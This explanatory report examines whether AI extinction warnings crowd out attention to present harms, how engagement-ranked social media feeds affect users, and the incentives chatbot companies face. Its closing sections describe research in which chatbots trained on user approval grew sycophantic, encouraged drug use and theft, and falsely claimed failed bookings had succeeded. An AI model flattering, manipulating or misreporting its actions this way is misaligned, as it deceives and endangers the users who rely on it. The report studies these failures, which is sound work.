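Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the COVID-19 pandemic to study worry and attention separately. They surveyed people in the United States, Italy and China about various threats and tracked Twitter and news coverage. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They found the same result in a large American sample that they followed over time. It is therefore fairly plausible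 that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, but there is less reason to think they make people worry less about those harms. However, the pandemic closed schools and filled the news for months, so it probably took far more attention from other subjects than a warning about AI would.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the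 samples for gender and ideology.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate dangers, or its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the quality of the writing consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

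Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings, in points on the scale, with the adjusted p-value in brackets. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

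| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability for existential harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
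| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. If people had a limited amount of worry, worrying more about existential harm would leave less for immediate harm, and the four rows on immediate harm should show decreases. Only one of their seven figures is negative, and the only one that is clearly statistically significant, in Study 1, is an increase.

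In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that just missed statistical significance. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people in Study 3. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way for that study, so a fall of 0.2 remains possible there but a fall of 0.4 doesn't. Chance is the most likely explanation for the Study 2 result, since Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look striking by luck. But half the people in Study 2 were British and nobody in Study 3 was, so the experiments can't rule out a small effect in Britain.

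In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the two about equally for impact, even though existential harms included catastrophe for the whole species. Perhaps people give anything bad a high rating, in which case the scale would not show a change in which harms they prioritize.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Reading five headlines in a survey is very different from following the news for three years. The study also covered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses,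 so it provides little evidence about loneliness or compulsive use.

A more basic limit is that the ratings don't make participants choose between risks. A participant can give ten out of ten to both extinction and biased software, but a committee has limited time, and time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Legislators also answer to party leaders, donors and lobbyists, and a foundation's trustees may never consult the public. A few hundred such people decide most of what happens, and they could switch from one subject to the other while the average reader stayed as worried as before about both.

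### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

In late 2023, an Effective Altruism Forum user looked beyond surveys for signs that extinction warnings were drawing attention away from present harms. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people giving these warnings than to their critics. He collected five kinds of evidence about what had happened since the warnings became prominent that spring.

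He began with policy, where present harms were still getting attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes, elections and workers' rights. At the British summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction. The author accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought an international meeting would naturally choose dangers that cross borders. The protections in Biden's order ended when Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Because he revoked the whole order, their loss is hard to blame on too much concern about extinction.

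To study search interest, the author used Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple statistical model. The model allowed for general interest in AI, which could raise searches for everything at once, and assumed that no other hidden cause affected searches for both extinction and present harms. For ten of the 14 topics he tested, the effect of extinction searches was indistinguishable from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a series usually varies, searches for the critic Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3. He named copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, but the table also shows a fall of 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a margin of error that just excludes zero. The model isn't reliable enough to support firm conclusions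 from either fall. For example, it also implied that interest in extinction slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, who is known mainly for working on that risk.

Critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker. The faster growth may show only that a public dispute draws attention to both sides.

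The funding figures are more useful because grants pay for work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The author warned that grants take months to arrange, so the figures might not yet show a change in donors' priorities. Opposing the warnings could also have made the critics better known and so helped them attract money.

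His last comparison was with environmentalism. Concern about climate change could have drawn attention away from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. An expert he cited thought it had not, because rich countries had cleaned up much of their air before they took up climate change, and poor countries had never forgotten their pollution. But as the author admitted, deaths from pollution could have fallen even if climate campaigns had slowed efforts to reduce it, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether extinction warnings distract from present harms.

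He called each kind of evidence weak and claimed only that together they gave "some reason to think" that crowding out had not happened so far. He also doubted that the question mattered, arguing that people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about. That goes too far, because a donor who takes both dangers seriously would still want to know whether publicising one damages work on the other.

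Later figures support one of his points, that the legislative agenda for AI was not a fixed size. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports fewer than 200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. Catastrophic-risk bills could therefore multiply without displacing other AI bills, though other subjects, such as housing, may have lost time instead.

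The warnings may also have been too weak to draw much attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. They work for campaigning and policy groups and were arguing for a different message, but their conclusion suggests that evidence from before 2026 is a weak guide to the effect of warnings that do mobilise the public.

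### The distraction argument and the firms' motives

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the critics' complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. If both premises are true, it follows that the talk does distract from those harms.

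They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about the risks of their industries, and they usually played those risks down. Companies do talk about present harms when their brands are at stake, as Google did when its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians have also acted on present harms. In 2024, Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

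The last example is out of date, because Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill on catastrophic risk, a year later. The analysis also depends heavily on the 2023 forum study, so the two aren't independent evidence, and one of the co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A larger problem is that the four effects leave out the simplest complaint, that research time and grants are limited. A critic could give up all four and still hold that a researcher who spends a year on extinction has not spent it on loneliness. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real; for example, someone worried about bias might put cleaning up training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think that useless. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", which is fair if they mean that nobody has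 shown it to be true.

An essay in Undark argues that the people who profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat demands less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, since frightened politicians tend to regulate more. Some of the proposals before Congress in late 2026 support this reply, because they contain restrictions that a company hoping to avoid regulation would be unlikely to request. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), one bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, and another, still in preparation, would create criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

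OpenAI's response to state bills offers some evidence for both sides. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from a group that lobbies for start-ups, reports that the company opposed earlier state bills on frontier models and then endorsed one in Illinois that requires outside audits from 2028. The earlier opposition suggests that rules on catastrophic risk do burden firms. But the endorsement came after California and New York had passed similar laws, when a large company might well prefer a single standard that it could afford and smaller rivals could not. A proper test of the charge would compare what each firm spent fighting bills on catastrophic risk with what it spent fighting bills on present harms.

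Even if AI firms were shown to promote extinction warnings to distract the public from present harms, they might not be succeeding. The warnings could also still be true, and many of the people who give them, including academics and employees who have resigned, have no product to protect.

### Laws on chatbots and laws on catastrophe

In American states, laws addressing present harms from chatbots have advanced faster than laws on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings about extinction used up legislators' time. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and 14 new laws by 1 July, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled states. In 2025, only California and New York had passed such laws. Those two states also passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier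 models that year, but by July 2026 only Illinois was close to joining them, and Connecticut had adopted just the whistleblower protections.

That autumn, while extinction was on the front pages, California and New York passed stricter rules on engagement optimisation. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to audits, and banned addictive features on social media for users under 16. On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that lists 12 forbidden features for chatbots that talk to minors. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that these include flattery, claims to have human emotions, and engagement optimisation that overrides the product's safety guardrails. The law does not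 define "flattery" or "sycophancy", so it may be hard to enforce.

Congress has done less, but it has acted on some present harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes (Homeland Security Newswire, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*). In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) attributes its uncertain future to differences with the Senate's versions. The bills on catastrophic risk had not become law either.

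The critics' case looks better on employment. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* mentions state bills on AI at work, but the federal measures for workers that Crowell & Moring describe are mostly a proposed retraining fund and a commission to suggest further measures. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), which covers only five states, listed new laws on AI developers and none on employment, health care or consumers. A reader of that list alone would conclude that legislators were paying more attention to catastrophic risk than to present harms, but California and New York, two of the five, passed their new rules on chatbots within three months.

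Rules against discrimination by algorithms did even worse. Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of broad protections in 2026, after Colorado cut back its law. Discrimination is a central concern of many of the critics, and efforts to regulate it faltered as warnings about extinction became more prominent. But if another subject displaced it, that subject was more likely chatbots than extinction, given how few frontier-model bills the states considered. Brennen also points to an executive order of December 2025, in which Trump threatened to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" but exempted rules on child safety. Whatever they thought about extinction, legislators who wanted to avoid a fight with Washington had a good reason to focus on chatbots and child safety instead of discrimination.

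The rise in chatbot laws doesn't prove that the warnings were harmless either. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) attributes legislators' interest in chatbots to court cases and incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged young people to think about suicide. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* gives much of the credit to the older campaign for children's safety online. Without any talk of extinction, the states might have passed more chatbot laws, fewer or the same number, and we can't tell which from the dates the laws passed. California and New York led on both subjects, but this is weak evidence because large legislatures with many staff tend to lead on most things. A better test would compare what happened to other AI bills in similar states, only some of which spent a session on a frontier-model bill.

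A federal act on catastrophic risk could also crowd out protections against present harms, even if people's worry and attention didn't change. It could override state AI laws in general, including the new chatbot rules. Whether it does depends on how it is drafted. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own terms.

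## What harm competition for attention does on social media

Researchers have measured the effects of competition for attention better on social media than anywhere else. Most of the effects they have found on individual users over days or months are small. The clearest sign of serious harm comes from a study in which many students offered to pay to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok.

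### How a feed ranks posts

A feed algorithm selects the posts a user sees and puts them in order. When someone opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of action, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The system typically multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that engineers choose to reflect how much the company values the action. It then adds up the results for each post and puts the post with the highest total at the top.

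In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a repost 4, a reply 10 and two minutes spent on the post 5. The last column gives the user's considered opinion of each kind of post, from −1 (she never wants to see it) to 1 (she always does).

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Linger | Score | Considered opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at the other party | 8% | 4% | 9% | 4% | 1.34 | −0.4 |
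| Friend's baby photos | 30% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| Guide to the new bus timetable | 10% | 3% | 1% | 8% | 0.72 | 0.5 |

The insult scores 0.08 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.34, so it ranks first, although she wants it least. Two thirds of its score comes from the chance that she will reply, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the engineers cut the weight of a reply to 1, the bus guide comes first with 0.63, the insult second with 0.53, and the baby photos, which she wants most, last with 0.44. Changing the weights can't reliably give her what she would choose, because none of the four actions measures it.

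The ranking also affects later rankings. If she replies to the insult, the system may raise its estimate of the chance that she will reply to the next one from 9 to 12 per cent, which gives the next insult a score of 1.64. The author of the bus guide notices that insults reach far more people. Some such authors will write angrier posts and others will give up, which changes what there is to read even for users who have turned the algorithm off. If arguing brings people back to the app, engagement optimisation will also favour versions of the algorithm that show more insults.

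### Whether users want what feeds show them

To study a real feed, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the person about every tweet.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 moves the average tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations.

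The researchers then asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The example of the insult therefore represents political tweets fairly, but not the rest of the feed. This evidence gives people who use Twitter for other topics, such as football and recipes, little reason to complain.

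Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person would have seen in a feed of the ten tweets they most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party, while hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might do better. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and readers did not see more of their own side. Still, the result suggests that platforms may not be able to repair public debate simply by giving people what they say they want.

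### Harm to public debate

Hostile posts do not necessarily make their readers hostile. The largest tests took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a sample of users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political posts and more untrustworthy posts on both platforms. Their polarisation did not change significantly, either on the issues or in how they felt about the two parties.

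Other experiments in the project changed the feed in different ways and also found no effect on political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users and reduced the share of posts that came from politically like-minded sources from about 54 per cent to 36 per cent. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes a trial with about 23,000 Facebook users, some of whom saw no reshared posts for three months. These users also saw much less political news, but their attitudes stayed the same. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a trial that removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of nearly 63,000 users for six weeks before the vote and found no detectable effect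 on polarisation or turnout.

One criticism of this project is that Facebook changed its algorithm during the experiments. According to University College Dublin, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures from about the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these measures reduced misinformation in the group that kept the normal feed. The comparison by Guess and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to how much misinformation the algorithm spreads at other times. The measures might also have hidden an effect on polarisation, but nobody has shown that they did.

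An experiment that directly changed people's exposure to hostile political posts got a different result. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) without the platform's help to install a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted the post as hostile if it had at least four. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

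People then rated how they felt about the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that each change equals three or more years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because two degrees out of 100 is a small change. The uncertainty range for the first figure is also wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts once people return to their normal feed. Seeing more hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the survey at the end found no lasting effect on their emotions.

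This result contradicts the Facebook experiments less than it seems to. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a change of 2.11 degrees is about 0.11 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The treatments also differed. Like-minded friends post a lot about family and meals, so showing fewer of their posts removes many harmless ones along with the hostile ones.

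Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile posts down had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted things. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, against 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent against 4.96, but in a study of this size such differences could easily be chance. If they are, a platform could make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement, and competition would be a poor excuse for not doing it. But a platform can run the same test on millions of people, and if it found a fall that large, engineers whose job is to raise engagement would probably drop the change.

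The largest independent experiment suggests another reason why the Facebook studies found so little, which is that switching an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own algorithm or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. About three quarters had already been using the algorithm, and switching it off did not change their political attitudes. But switching it on made the views of people who had been using the chronological feed more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

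The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and some of them began to follow conservative activists. People tend to keep following such accounts, so they still see the posts after they switch the algorithm off. An experiment that removes an algorithm after years of use may therefore find no effect because most of the effect has already happened and doesn't reverse. This explanation is good but unproven, since only about 1,200 participants started with the chronological feed, and people who deliberately choose it may react differently from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on polarisation or wellbeing in either direction.

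The worry is that a company can move political opinion with a ranking rule that voters can't inspect, and that dropping the rule may not move opinion back. A shift to the right or left is not a harm in itself. In 2023 the rule on X favoured one side, so these results may not apply to other platforms or even to X under another owner.

Fears about false news have also exceeded what the evidence supports. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* reviews research showing that political misinformation makes up a tiny part of what circulates on social media and that Americans seldom share it. Falsehoods spread further and faster than truths on Twitter, but researchers have not found the same pattern on every platform.

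### Effects that short experiments cannot detect

Nearly all these experiments change the feed of one person at a time. That person's friends, newspapers and members of parliament still use the ordinary algorithm and learn from it what gets attention. This is a bit like testing leaded petrol by giving one driver unleaded fuel and measuring the lead in his blood. He would still breathe the same air, so the test would find almost no effect, however harmful the lead was. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Facebook studies, which could not measure how the algorithm changes what people choose to post.

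Slow effects are also hard to detect. Suppose feeds raise hostility between parties by 0.02 standard deviations a year. After 15 years the total would be 0.3, larger than any effect on attitudes in these experiments. But the effect over three months would be only 0.005, and an experiment would have to be 24 times as sensitive as the one by Nyhan and colleagues to detect it.

None of this is evidence that such an effect exists. If a harm is too slow for any experiment to detect, people can claim it is as large as they like. Other research has looked for long-term changes in users' beliefs without finding them. The best way to test for such effects is to compare whole communities. For example, Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, and found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. Comparisons like this are rare because most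 platforms open to everybody at once.

### The collective trap

Economists have tried to measure what users lose because everybody else uses a platform too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that a computer would generate an offer for anyone chosen to take part. A student willing to accept less than the offer would deactivate the account and receive the full offer, and a student who wanted more would not be invited. The students had a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much could not raise the payment but could make them miss an offer they would have accepted. The table shows the average answers among each platform's users.

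| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need to leave when the other students had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

The first row shows how economists usually value a free product, and by that measure TikTok is worth a lot to its users. The last row reverses the conclusion. If a world without TikTok is worth $0, the average user values being on TikTok along with everyone else at −$24, and leaving alone is $55 worse, at −$79. It is therefore rational for a student to stay on TikTok even while preferring that it didn't exist.

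Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Here the users are stuck, unlike in the two-firm example, where the companies could not risk holding back. A single platform with no rivals could trap users just as well. A company can also use the trap to raise demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. Their example is Apple, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles on an iPhone, so that teenagers can see who doesn't own one.

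About 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. A later policy brief by the same economists, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), includes students who didn't use TikTok, which raises the average payment from $24 to $43. At $24 every four weeks, each user's loss would be $312 a year. But people might value a whole year without TikTok differently, and these were students answering during the summer holidays.

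The students were not typical users either. Most were women, and only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused may like the platforms more. In response to a simpler question, 57 per cent of the Instagram users who were willing to take part said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, as did 39 per cent of those who were not, which makes about 47 per cent overall. The trap therefore seems to affect about half of these students, but nobody knows the figure for adults.

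It is also unclear what the students were paying for. They still wanted $39 to leave when other students had been asked to leave, so they must enjoy the videos for their own sake. Yet they would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Part of the $24 might reflect disapproval of TikTok, or irritation with friends who stare at their phones. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues asked another group about map apps and found that people did not want to get rid of those. This shows that students don't dislike apps in general, but hardly anyone disapproves of maps, so the test can't show how much of the $24 was disapproval.

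When the researchers asked people who wished the platforms didn't exist why they still used them, the most common answer was fear of missing out. That fear may be exaggerated. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines a French experiment from 2022 with earlier ones in which people left Facebook while their friends stayed on it. Their wellbeing rose by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. That improvement is tiny, but if leaving alone were as bad as the students feared, we would expect wellbeing to fall. Wellbeing might rise more if everybody left together, though people would also lose some knowledge of the news, as those who quit Facebook did.

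### Whether competition between feeds could help

In the two-firm example, competition appears to cause the harm. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a computer simulation to test whether competition could instead reduce it. In the simulation, 1,000 users in a network each either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them. A user gains most by cheating a cooperator, and users tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. A user who is unhappy with a cheating neighbour can ask a recommender system for a new contact. Each request counts as engagement, so a recommender that keeps introducing users to cheats will get a lot of engagement.

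Carvalho compared simple rules that stood in for real recommenders. Only 6 per cent of users ended up cooperating when everybody used the rule that represented engagement maximising, compared with 52 per cent when everybody used a rule that introduced them to cooperators. Carvalho then let the rules compete by allowing users to copy the recommender of a neighbour who was doing better. Even when the engagement rule started with 90 per cent of the users and the cooperative rule with 10 per cent, 47 per cent of all users ended up cooperating. Competition therefore produced nearly as much cooperation as a monopoly using the cooperative rule, and far more than a monopoly using the engagement rule.

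The simulation leaves out the things that trap the students. Its users keep all their contacts when they change recommenders, and they can see which of their neighbours are better off. A student who gives up TikTok loses touch with what her friends are doing there, and she can't easily tell whether people on another app are happier. The engagement rule was also a weak competitor, because it introduced people at random. Carvalho lacked the computing power to train a proper engagement maximiser for such a large network, and warns that a real one might treat users well until it became dominant and then exploit them.

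Competition can plausibly help when people can change feeds without losing their friends. The real market would become more like the simulated one if a law let another company rank the posts a user sees while her contacts stayed where they were, but not if a second TikTok launched with its own separate users.

### What generative AI adds

Generative AI makes it very cheap to test large numbers of posts on a feed. Suppose one post in a thousand becomes a great success. Someone who writes three posts a day would wait about eleven months, on average, for a success, while a program that produces a thousand a day would average one daily. The person running the program can ignore the failures and doesn't need to know why the successful posts worked. Authors used to need some sense of what would make people angry, but now they can find out by trial and error, much as the platforms do.

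Language models also make it easier to find hostile posts and move them down a feed. Piccardi and colleagues could rearrange people's feeds within seconds only because a language model read the posts for them. When Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 label tweets, they got broadly the same results as with human readers. Platforms had much cruder tools for finding hostile posts before language models, but they have no more incentive to demote those posts now than they did then.

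In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. People who expected endless synthetic video to replace human performers within a year or two were at least too early. But synthetic videos can spread without a separate app, because ordinary feeds rank them the same way as any other post.

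News organisations face a more immediate problem from answer engines, which answer a question directly instead of listing links. The user is usually better off, at least for now, because she gets an answer faster, but the site that paid for the reporting gets no visit. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Some of the gap between 8 and 15 per cent may be due to differences in what people searched for, since Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others.

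If the whole gap is due to the summaries, and half of all searches produce one, visits from search fall by about 23 per cent. A hypothetical local news site earns 100 a year, half of it from advertising, and spends 95, mostly on salaries. If search brings in half of its visitors, its total traffic falls by nearly 12 per cent and its advertising income drops from 50 to about 44, turning a profit of 5 into a small loss. Feeds won't necessarily make up the difference. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, news outlets supplied 27 per cent of the posts in X's chronological feed but only 11 per cent in its algorithmic feed.

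A site in that position will probably lay off a reporter, and perhaps another the following year. People who never read the site are also worse off, because officials behave better when somebody might write about them. An experiment that changed the feeds of a few thousand people would not detect this loss, because the control group loses the reporter too.

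## What harm chatbots do when they compete for users

Chatbot companies face some of the same incentives as social media companies. Experiments show that training a chatbot to please its users can make it flatter or deceive them. There is much less evidence that any company's pursuit of revenue has harmed users this way. The closest case is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days. In the largest study of real conversations, fewer than one in a thousand were serious cases, but people have so many conversations with chatbots that this could mean tens of thousands of cases a day.

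### How users' approval gets into a chatbot

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it to give better answers. OpenAI describes this second stage in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it, and the company decides how much each signal counts.

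Suppose a user asks about a business plan with an obvious flaw. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If quality makes up 80 per cent of the combined score, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.64. If the two count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever approval counts for more than 40 per cent, so a company can end up with a flattering chatbot just by changing the weight it gives to approval.

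Users' approval can also affect which version of a chatbot the company releases. OpenAI tests a candidate version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how much they use it. A company that cared most about retention, the share of users who come back, could choose versions by that number or train on it directly.

Advertising can make extra chatbot use profitable. Suppose each reply costs the company 0.2 cents in computing. A subscriber pays $20 a month however much she uses the chatbot, so the company wants her to renew but loses money on each extra reply. A free user sees an advertisement after every fifth reply, which earns the company 2 cents, or 0.4 cents per reply. Each extra reply to a free user therefore makes a profit, as each extra minute does on a social media feed.

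The comparison with feeds is weaker still because chatbot companies also sell to employers, who have little use for long conversations. Users can also change chatbots without losing touch with their friends, so they are less trapped than the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok. But easy switching protects only people who can tell good advice from flattery, and others may switch to a more flattering chatbot.

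### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings. They started with a small, safety-trained model from Meta and used other language models to simulate users, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model towards responses the simulated users liked, and repeated the process.

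The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, a user told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. In another, a user wanted to book a trip but couldn't see that the booking tool was broken. In the other two, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and theft, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed to have made bookings that had failed. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

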